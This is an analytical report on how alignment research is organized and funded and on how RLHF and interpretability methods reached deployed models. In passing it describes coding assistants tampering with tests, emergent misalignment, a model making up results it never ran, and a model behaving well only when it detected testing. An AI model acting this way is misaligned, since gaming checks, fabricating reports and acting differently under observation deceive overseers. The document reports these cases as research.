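Tsao's plan would pay companies to host hybrids. A government can also keep basic and applied research in separate institutes and build links between them, or join the two for a few years by contract. Germany has kept the two kinds of research apart since the late 1940s, with basic research in the Max Planck Society and applied research in the Fraunhofer Society. Each society has its own institutes, money and management.

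### Max Planck and the case for separation

According to Science|Business, the Max Planck Society runs 86 institutes and facilities in the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. It favors fields that are new or need unusual amounts of money or time, and organizes research around individual scientists.

The chemist Karl Ziegler's work is perhaps the best historical case for this approach. In 1943 he agreed to direct a coal research institute in Mülheim, which later joined the Max Planck Society, on condition that he could study any carbon compounds he liked, whether or not they related to coal. Ten years later, his group was investigating an odd result caused by a trace of nickel when it found catalysts that turn ethylene gas into polyethylene at ordinary pressure. Chemical companies soon bought licenses, and Ziegler shared the Nobel Prize in 1963. A director who had to justify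 each project to the coal industry would probably not have been working on the problem.

Ziegler's discovery was also unusually easy to pass on. Companies already had customers for polyethylene made at high pressure, and their chemists could test his recipe in their own laboratories. Like Langmuir and Pasteur, he is also an example people choose because he succeeded.

### How contracts steer Fraunhofer

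Fraunhofer has 75 institutes and more than 30,000 employees. Its rules limit base funding from the federal and state governments to a third of its research budget, and the institutes have to win the rest. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, 31.0 percent of that budget in 2025 came from industry and 30.1 percent from federal and state projects. Another 10 percent came from the European Union and other outside sources, and the remaining share, about 29 percent, was base funding.

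This affects which problems researchers choose. If a director likes a problem that no company or ministry will pay for, she can pursue it only with base funding, which also has to prepare the institute for its next contracts. Each institute is a separate profit center. In 2025 Fraunhofer introduced a viability indicator for institutes that covers their immediate finances, balance of revenue sources and long-term capacity for innovation. Fraunhofer regards the pressure to win contracts as a strength, and expects base funding to support work that will become useful within five to ten years. Bell Labs, by contrast, funded research through a levy that the telephone companies could not withdraw.

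An alignment institute on Fraunhofer's model would depend partly on AI companies for contracts. It would easily find clients for a problem like the coding assistant that tampers with tests, but few would pay for a theory of agents. Public contracts could correct this only if the officials awarding them looked further ahead than the companies.

### Do firms gain from working with Fraunhofer?

*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) matched Fraunhofer's confidential contract records with a survey of German firms. It estimated that a 1 percent increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. The effects were stronger for firms that worked with Fraunhofer repeatedly, and when the aim was to create technology rather than only to introduce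 existing technology.

In a VoxEU column, the research team added that firms with larger contracts later employed a higher share of graduates and earned more of their sales from new products. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need knowledgeable staff to use outside research. A contract may help a firm build up such staff as well as solve its immediate problem.

The size of the estimates is harder to believe. For a firm with sales of €10 million and Fraunhofer contracts worth €100,000, the main result, read literally, implies that another €1,000 of contracts would bring in about €130,000 of sales. A separate calculation in the VoxEU column put the gain at about €13 of sales for each euro spent, a tenth of what the main result implies for this firm.

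Successful firms may also be more likely to hire Fraunhofer in the first place. To rule this out, Comin and colleagues used a statistical method that constructs a substitute for chance differences, such as the luck in the NIH's rankings, from patterns in how widely the data are scattered. It is difficult to confirm that such a substitute is valid. One of the four researchers, Torben Schubert, was also affiliated with a Fraunhofer institute when Comin and colleagues (2018) released an earlier version. The study is reasonable evidence that contract research helps the firms that buy it, but weak evidence of how much it helps. It doesn't measure what happens to problems that no one pays to have researched.

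### The gap between the two societies

In spring 2004, more than half a century after their founding, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies began talks on how to support joint projects, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cooperation with Fraunhofer*. Fraunhofer says the aim is to connect basic and applied research. Individual institutes may well have worked together earlier, but the societies evidently thought that results were not passing between the two kinds of research well enough without help.

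One joint project measured the stiffness of cells, which helps in diagnosis because tumor cells are softer than healthy ones. The Max Planck Society reports that its researchers invented an optical method for measuring between 100 and 1,000 cells a second, and Fraunhofer's engineers took on automating it. Each side could work separately because the problem stayed the same while the method passed from one to the other. By contrast, a theory about how one generation of AI models behaves may be out of date by the time a second institute has turned it into a tool.

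Universities provide another link. Many Fraunhofer scientists hold joint university posts, and ZEW's *Knowledge Transfer in Public Research Better than Believed* reports that German firms collaborate with universities in half of the cases where they use scientific findings to innovate. Germany's success is weak evidence for a strict split, since much of the exchange between science and industry happens through institutions that do both kinds of research.

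Some work suits neither Max Planck nor Fraunhofer. A Max Planck scientist may get little credit for making a method reliable enough for people outside the lab to use, and a Fraunhofer institute needs someone to pay for the work. Work can therefore stall on a tool that hundreds of researchers would use but nobody would buy, or on a problem that has no customers yet, such as how to supervise future AI systems whose work people cannot check.

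### The ARPA model

The American Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958. Each program manager chooses a technical goal, assembles teams from universities and companies, and pays them to pursue it. The agency runs no research laboratories of its own. The Department of Energy copied this model in 2009 with ARPA-E. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's program directors serve renewable three-year terms set by law. They have wide discretion over which projects to recommend and don't have to follow reviewers' scores, but they must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

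The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes a program called SWITCHES, which aimed to make better transistors for power equipment such as motor drives and solar inverters. Silicon wastes more energy at high voltages, and other materials seemed likely to do better but were too risky for most industrial research. ARPA-E funded 14 projects, 11 of them on gallium nitride. About half worked on transistor design and half on the crystals underneath the transistors. The director and his staff were in touch with each project at least ten times a year, and they canceled two of the 14 within two years.

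The program combined the same two kinds of work as Bell's solid-state group, without putting everyone in one organization. But most of the big manufacturers did not take part, and the National Academies committee worried that the program lacked "catchers", companies able to manufacture the technology if it succeeded. Bell had Western Electric's factories for this, but a program cannot get factories by contracting with a university.

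The power to cancel projects also conflicts less than it seems to with Manso's finding that the threat of dismissal discourages people from exploring. A professor whose project ends still has a job, and ARPA-E's staff let teams change their milestones when an approach was not working. Cancellation would be a greater threat to someone who had left a secure post to join the project.

### Papers and patents from ARPA-E

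The Department of Energy is a good place to test the model because it otherwise divides research in the traditional way. Its Office of Science pays for basic research, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) pays for applied work. Anna Goldstein compared their awards with ARPA-E's for the National Academies:

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
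| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and slightly longer than those of the Office of Science. After Goldstein adjusted for such differences, researchers funded by the two published at the same rate, and their papers were cited about as often. ARPA-E's researchers still published more than EERE's. So ARPA-E's researchers obtained more patents than those funded by either office, without publishing less than the Office of Science's basic scientists.

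*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) examined whether the same award produced both a paper and a patent, using nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, mostly to companies and universities. In their 2017 working paper, Goldstein and Narayanamurti estimated that the odds of producing both were at least five times higher for ARPA-E awards than for similar awards from the rest of the department. They concluded that discovery and invention, which the government usually funds separately, are often parts of the same activity.

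That conclusion is plausible, but this measure inherently favors ARPA-E. If the Office of Science pays for a discovery and EERE pays another team to turn it into an invention, the divided system has worked, yet neither award counts as producing both. Papers and patents per award or per dollar are a fairer test. ARPA-E does well on that test too, although its staff encourage patents and the Office of Science does not aim for them.

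The joint result is also less common than one might assume from the odds. Only 13 percent of ARPA-E's awards in the National Academies comparison had led to a patent, so at most 13 percent could have produced the joint result. More patents would follow, because ARPA-E's patents took four years on average and most projects were younger than that.

Projects in which several organizations divided the work were significantly more likely to produce a paper, a patent or further funding. This is the most direct evidence that joining separate institutions by contract can work. But strong projects may attract partners more easily, so the partnerships may not have caused the success. Goldstein's comparison also left out projects led by the department's national laboratories, some of which are permanent hybrids, so it shows that ARPA-E compares well with separate funding offices, but not that a program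 can outperform a permanent laboratory.

### From patents to products

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with other American clean-energy startups. The winners went on to obtain patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a likely range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but then rejected did no better than other startups, so the kind of company that applies does not explain the difference, though the agency's staff may have been good at spotting inventive companies.

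The winners did better in business than the rejected applicants, but they were not significantly more likely than similar startups to survive, be acquired or go public. The estimate of the venture capital they raised ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised. Goldstein and colleagues had only 25 companies to study, so they could have missed a large benefit. Even so, the program's success in invention was much clearer than its success in getting inventions into use.

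According to a later advocacy sheet by the Association of American Universities (AAU (2025)), ARPA-E had spent $4.21 billion on more than 1,700 projects, which had attracted nearly $15 billion of private money and produced 1,225 patents. That is one patent for every $3.4 million, compared with $8.2 million in the earlier count. The difference is probably partly because older projects had had time to finish the patent process. The private money is weaker evidence of ARPA-E's effect, since investors might have backed many of the same companies anyway.

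### When the model fits

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on technologies at the start of an S-curve, in fields where existing institutions develop new ideas poorly. On an S-curve, a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Early on, a manager with money and a clear goal can bring together people who would not otherwise work on the technology. Later, companies can see the profit and need less help.

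Alignment seems to meet both conditions. Methods for supervising systems more capable than people are at an early stage, and companies capture only part of the benefit of developing them. But it is hard to tell which slow-moving technology is about to improve. The National Academies illustrated this with a century of data on how much information a dollar could store. Magnetic tape had nearly stopped improving by the mid-1980s, while magnetic disks had improved quickly until about 1970 and then more slowly for 15 years. Both overtook printed paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, but punch cards never did. A manager with a three-year term could easily have canceled tape and kept funding punch cards.

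This organizational model therefore needs a goal that people can check within a few years, even if the full benefit comes much later. A suitable goal would be to predict which of a given set of training runs will produce a model that tampers with its tests. "Explain what an agent is" would be unsuitable, because a programme director could not tell whether a team was one year or thirty years from an answer.

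### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit that builds one tool or dataset for other researchers to use. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) proposed teams of full-time scientists, engineers and executives, each with $20 million to $100 million for about five years. Each team would have a target fixed in advance, such as making a measurement system ten times sharper. Such work can stall between Max Planck's basic research and Fraunhofer's applied research. Universities rarely employ engineering teams of that size, and investors have little reason to pay for something that everyone can use for free.

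In 2021, Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches focused research organizations. Four years and almost a dozen launches later, they and two colleagues reviewed the experience in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, which describes a typical team as 10 to 30 people with $20 million to $50 million for three to seven years. One such team costs as much as 8 to 20 ARPA-E projects, which average about $2.5 million each, so choosing the wrong problem is expensive.

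The early plans used fixed numerical milestones like DARPA's, and these worked badly. The founders found that they could not forecast the right milestones years in advance and that teams learned most from failed attempts. Milestones borrowed from startups, such as revenue growth, did not suit the work either. The founders now keep a fixed long-term aim but revise the near-term goals several times a year, with set points for considering whether to stop.

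Recruitment was easier than they had feared. Senior scientists gave up academic freedom to build shared tools, which suggests that a mission can reduce *z*, the extra pay that researchers want for accepting direction. But FROs still struggled to compete on pay with large technology companies for some technical staff, and an FRO working on alignment would want many of the same people.

One FRO has reported methods that let researchers studying proteins process nearly thirty times as many samples together. Another supports Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Lean has become important for AI systems that prove theorems, but it existed before the FRO did, so the FRO deserves credit for developing and spreading it rather than for the original idea. A third is trying to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold.

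These examples come from the founders, who have an interest in the model. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced an outside study of the first British group, but the study is in partnership with Convergent's British arm and is mainly about how the organizations start. Governments are backing the model despite the limited evidence. The National Science Foundation has announced a program of up to $1 billion for similar independent laboratories, according to FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. In April 2026 Convergent Research (2026) and a British government agency launched two more FROs, one to map connections in living brains and one to monitor ecosystems.

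An FRO also has to find an organization to take over its work before its money runs out. Marblestone and Gamick ask teams to plan from the start whether that will be a foundation, a government or a company. They found that a team has to find users for its tool as well as build a working prototype, and that finding users is a kind of product development.

### When to separate and when to use a contract

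Of the three, ARPA-E has the best evidence on research productivity, because Goldstein and her colleagues compared its projects with others. Nobody has made such a comparison for the German system as a whole or for FROs. ARPA-E's advantage in patents is large enough that selection and encouragement probably do not explain all of it. But the comparison covers only a few years, and Ziegler's catalysts came after ten years of free research.

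The arrangements differ most in who can choose an unpopular problem. A scientist at Max Planck can choose one and work on it for decades. A program director at ARPA-E can choose one without persuading a committee of reviewers, but a successor may drop it. An FRO's founders choose once and then have to build what they promised. Fraunhofer's institutes have the least room for unpopular problems. If researchers in a field are unsure which ideas matter, the field should include some scientists with Max Planck's kind of freedom and several program directors who disagree with one another.

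Technology transfer is strongest where a user takes part from the beginning. Fraunhofer's industrial clients have already agreed to pay for the research, whereas ARPA-E and the FROs often have to look for someone to adopt their results. A funder of alignment research could require an AI company to commit engineers and model access before a programme begins, and to test the result on a model it plans to release. If no company agreed, the funder would at least learn this before spending the money.

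Separate institutes work well when the subject changes slowly, people on the applied side can understand the results, and nobody needs the results soon. Much of the mathematics of agents meets the first condition, since a theorem remains true when companies replace their models. It meets the other two if AI companies employ people who can understand it and dangerous systems don't arrive soon. Research on the behavior of current models fails the first condition, because a developer may already have replaced the model that a separate institute is studying.

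A program can replace a permanent hybrid when the goal is clear, the participants can get the equipment and data they need, and somebody is ready to take over the result. Building an open interpretability tool or a shared set of test cases would qualify. A permanent organization has the advantage when the important questions come out of daily work on a system, as Langmuir's did at General Electric, because those questions can't be written into a contract in advance.

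## Who does alignment research, and on which problems

A funder choosing between an institute, a program and a team inside a company needs to know who already works on which problems. Most counts of researchers or papers cover "AI safety", which includes alignment research as well as some work on misuse and reliability. The totals differ mainly because the counts use different definitions of the field.

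### Counting people

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that technical AI safety research employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical subjects, up from 100. McAleese listed 70 technical organizations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at the size of each one's staff.

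The guesses for AI companies look low: 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When readers questioned these figures, McAleese agreed that they might be underestimates, partly because they leave out staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese attributed the revisions to newly added organizations and to a simpler method, which assumes that every organization has always been its present size.

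The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson arrived at a much higher count, which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes. She found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined staff. OpenAI alone had about 200, more than 13 times McAleese's figure. Growth is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Olson probably included people who build filters or enforce rules against misuse, whom McAleese would not count as researchers.

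Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives similar proportions. Safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at the highest-ranked of five AI companies and less than 1 percent at the lowest. Arb Research also estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behavior through training, mostly in the companies' product-oriented teams. Including them would nearly double McAleese's total, but whether they should be included depends on how much of the companies' applied work is alignment research, a question Ngo raised.

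Arb Research's percentages leave out AI systems, which now do part of the research. Headcounts are therefore becoming a worse measure of effort, especially at companies that can give each researcher a lot of computing power.

### Counting papers

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of those accepted) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers.

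Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract. A second model matched 98 percent of the decisions about which papers concerned safety or ethics, but only 85 percent of those about whether that concern was central enough to count. Their definition of safety, which leaves out most general work on making models reliable, matters more than these errors. Their method classed as safety only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that two other researchers, Roytburg and Miller, had put in that category.

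The number of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while the number of dedicated staff grew by less than 50 percent, based on McAleese's estimate of 21 percent a year. Many of the new papers probably come from academics and students who also write about other subjects. Some researchers may also have started calling their existing work safety research.

Interpretability, alignment training, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72 percent of the safety papers from all six years. Agent foundations accounts for 37 papers, or 1.7 percent. Its output stayed almost level, with about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent as other safety work grew. Papers on attacking, defending and restraining models increased from about six to about 770 over the same period.

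Conference papers are also a poor measure of theoretical research. Silva and Oduro did not count workshop papers, journal articles or preprints, and much of the theoretical work that Arb Research lists appeared as posts on specialist websites.

The research also uses a narrow range of methods. About 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, and only about 1 percent study people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions harm to Black communities, which was Silva and Oduro's main concern. This is partly because they classed most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. But when they checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, they found only three that described racial harm as a safety problem. CSPO's question "Use for whom?" therefore applies to alignment research in general as well as to companies.

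### What companies chose to publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one topic. The table compares their results with those of Silva and Oduro, whose sample of conference papers includes some from companies. The two studies' categories match only roughly.

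| Topic | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and scalable oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 3% | 2% |
| Models deliberately made to misbehave | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | 0.9% |
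| Control of possibly misaligned AI | 0% | 0.1% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Safety by design means building AI on new principles that would give stronger reasons to expect it to be safe. Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues attributed the companies' choices to three incentives: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting models. RLHF helps with all three because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend users or give illegal advice. They put debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, in the same category as RLHF, but they expected companies to put more effort into RLHF because debate was years from practical use.

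A company has much less reason to study deception by training a model to deceive people. The experiment might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If a similar fault later caused an accident, the company could also find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim, because it had known about the danger. Companies also have less reason to pursue safety by design, because it does little for current products as long as they can keep improving those products with existing methods.

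These incentives explain the amount of interpretability research less well. Its commercial benefits were indirect, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's values and history might be the reason, but they left company values out of their general analysis because they could not tell how values would affect which topics companies chose.

Researchers also have some say in which problems they work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers work on what they want. He has a reason to say this, since he is competing for scientists, but it may still be broadly true if OpenAI has already narrowed the choice through hiring, as Bell Labs did.

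### What changed after 2024

Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to remain neglected: models deliberately made to misbehave, the safety of interacting AI systems, and safety by design. Their prediction about misbehaving models soon looked wrong. In 2025, researchers including a small group called Truthful AI reported that training a model on one narrow bad behavior could make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. This effect is known as emergent misalignment, and Arb Research lists 17 pieces of work on it from a single year. OpenAI studied what happens inside the affected models, and Anthropic tested methods of detecting lies on a varied set of dishonest models.

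Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue such work despite its incentives, but they seem to have underestimated how useful the work could be. A developer whose coding assistant learns to tamper with tests needs to know whether the assistant will start misbehaving elsewhere. Finding out why bad behavior spreads is use-inspired basic research, and AI companies are now doing some of it.

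Their forecast for control was better. They expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising, and by 2025 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams working on it. Yet in the six years they covered, Silva and Oduro found only two conference papers mainly about control and three about models made to misbehave. They gave each paper one main topic, and conferences publish results late, if at all, so someone who relied on their count would have missed two of the biggest changes in what companies study.

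The other two topics have changed less. Arb Research estimated that 20 to 25 people work on theory and tools for aligning several AI systems at once, with Google DeepMind among the funders. Most work on safety by design still happens outside the companies.

### Companies and universities compared

Universities write more papers on AI safety, but company papers get more attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six leading American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities contributed to 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies to 383. Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' research and 12 percent of the universities'.

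For generative AI as a whole, company papers received an average of 78 citations and university papers 22. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for joint papers by share of authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half. On safety alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' true lead is probably larger, because the data omitted about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on RLHF.

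Citations are weak evidence that company research is better. Other researchers have to cite a method if a popular product uses it, and company scientists can run experiments that universities cannot afford. The comparison also covers little theory, because Strauss and colleagues searched mainly for terms such as "language model", which papers on the mathematics of agents seldom contain.

One study found surprisingly few papers with authors from both groups, although researchers often move between them. The small number of joint papers may matter less than it seems, because people who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Personal contact was also important in Project Hindsight.

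Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what happens after companies release their models. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies may prefer not to publicize their own products' faults. Universities do not have that motive, but they lack records of how people use the models, so their small share could come from poor access rather than lack of interest.

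### Neglect, secrecy or division of labor

When a topic is missing from company papers, companies may be neglecting it, studying it in secret or sensibly leaving it to others. Secrecy is a likely reason when the topic is robustness, because publishing a defense can help people defeat it. Secrecy may also be spreading. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which was changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of a major product. Companies review papers before publication, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much work they have withheld.

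Papers on interacting AI systems were missing partly because of how Delaney and colleagues searched for them. Their method missed relevant research by Google DeepMind, for example because some titles lacked the right keywords.

None of the company safety teams that Arb Research lists is devoted to agent foundations. Companies have little commercial reason to hide such work, so they appear to leave it to others. Very few people elsewhere work on it. McAleese's list has eight people working on agent foundations in 2025, at three small organizations, and four more at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group. Arb Research's estimates for eight theoretical research programs total 14 to 73 people, which excludes its general entry for agent foundations and may count some people twice. By comparison, Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on reverse-engineering neural networks,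 which is only one branch of interpretability.

For the mathematics of agents, the field already has something like a split between basic and applied institutions. Interpretability also aims at understanding, but its researchers work in AI companies, startups, nonprofits and universities. The largest interpretability groups on McAleese's list are at Anthropic, the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Inside a company, though, interpretability research may have to prove useful. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler parts, after disappointing results on practical tasks. It is unclear from a count of papers whether this was a sensible correction or a loss of patience.

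A headcount also can't show whether a field is too small. McAleese pointed out that the Apollo program took about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation. But a very small field is fragile, whatever its ideal size. Until 2024, MIRI employed ten of the 18 people McAleese lists under agent foundations, so its decision to stop technical research removed more than half of them from the field.

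## How alignment methods travelled from idea to deployed system

Five lines of alignment research are documented well enough to trace from their origins to late 2026: RLHF, sparse dictionaries in interpretability, debate, agent foundations and emergent misalignment. Their histories can show whether any of the research reached a system that people use, which a count of people and papers can't.

### RLHF

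The mathematics behind RLHF dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry showed how to estimate competitors' strength from the results of paired contests. By about 2011, university researchers were using people's ratings and rankings in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They worked on small tasks. One group assumed that the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features, and another tested its method on simulated human answers.

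Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to modern neural networks. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind. One of its motives was the worry that a program may satisfy the reward its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. Its method has four steps:

1. The program acts, for example by moving a simulated robot, and the computer records what it does.
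2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give the clips scores that predict the person's choices.
4. The program learns to earn higher scores from the reward model, and its new behavior supplies more clips to compare.

The third step uses Bradley and Terry's formula. If two clips have total scores *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)). A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 percent to 71 percent. This assumption limits how much a careless answer can affect the reward model.

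The reward model is necessary because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, although nobody knew how to write a reward for one. They had to keep giving feedback during training because otherwise the program learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

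Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that earlier academic work had used the same basic approach. Their main contribution was to make it work at a larger scale. By showing short clips instead of whole performances, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as one earlier group with less than ten times the human labor.

A 2018 follow-up let the program start from human demonstrations, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). OpenAI then moved the method from robots and games to text. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote good answers for a language model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022 and made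 them the default in its paid service that month. It used nearly the same method for ChatGPT in November.

The companies learned of the academic ideas mostly through papers, but the method spread from one company to another as researchers moved. Christiano and Leike both worked on InstructGPT, after Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Two other members of the 2017 team, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic, which also used RLHF for its assistant. OpenAI also had little to sell in those years, which helped. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers could still do work that had no commercial use.

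Developers have since replaced parts of the method. In late 2022 Anthropic had a model judge answers against written principles, an approach now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In 2023 Stanford researchers showed how to train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers now often reward answers that pass an automatic check. These checks take few resources, but a coding assistant can earn the reward by tampering with its tests.

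Developers still use human judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says that current training often uses human or AI feedback, but that human labels are expensive and models can learn to exploit machine labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists choosing between answers as one of the tasks the company pays crowd workers to do.

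RLHF supports the case for hybrids, since people who worried about alignment developed it alongside the engineers who could use it. But it was applied work that also improved the product, so its quick adoption doesn't show that a company would be as quick to adopt a theory with no immediate commercial benefit.

### Sparse dictionaries

In the mid-1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They had a computer search for a set of small patterns, just a few of which could be added together to rebuild any patch of a natural photograph. The patterns it found resembled those the cells respond to. Signal processing researchers developed similar methods for compressing and recovering signals. They call the set of patterns a dictionary, and the method is "sparse" because each signal uses only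 a few entries.

Interpretability researchers had a related problem. Studying a language model's neurons one by one is confusing because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 a team at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A layer that holds 512 numbers has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are active at a time, the model can give each concept its own direction with little interference, and so store more concepts than it has neurons.

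Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions. They worked outside the large companies, at organizations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's 512 numbers as a combination of, say, 1,024 directions, or "features", and is trained to rebuild the original numbers from that combination. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt numbers plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

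To check the results, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activated each feature, then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. Features in the early layers scored much better than neurons or the output of older methods, but those in the final layer had almost no advantage. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write an "s" after one.

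Anthropic had been working on the same idea and published similar results within weeks. After that, much of the work was engineering, because a dictionary for a large model is expensive to train. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each extracted millions of features from a commercial model, and DeepMind released a collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma models so that outsiders could study them.

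The features then became a tool for checking models before release. In early 2026, Anthropic used them with other interpretability methods to investigate the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6. By September it was also using a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into a description in English. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that its strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run anything. According to the tool's description of its internal activity at that point, the model had never run the test and was making up the results. Anthropic reported several such patterns but did not consider any of them a sign of serious misalignment. English descriptions are easier to read than lists of features, but a model writes them, so auditors still need other evidence that they are right.

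### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind decided in 2025 to do less work on sparse autoencoders after a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar disguises, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

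The probe was almost perfect, even on new disguises. A classifier using one feature could not fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar disguises but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The features helped the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as how their text ended. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do that too.

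In late 2025 Nanda's team went further and gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) and the team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explain why. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. It learned more from trying to use them. It now wants each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models whose solution would be evidence of progress towards safety.

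Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving on existing tests, largely because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity that represented this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simpler method.

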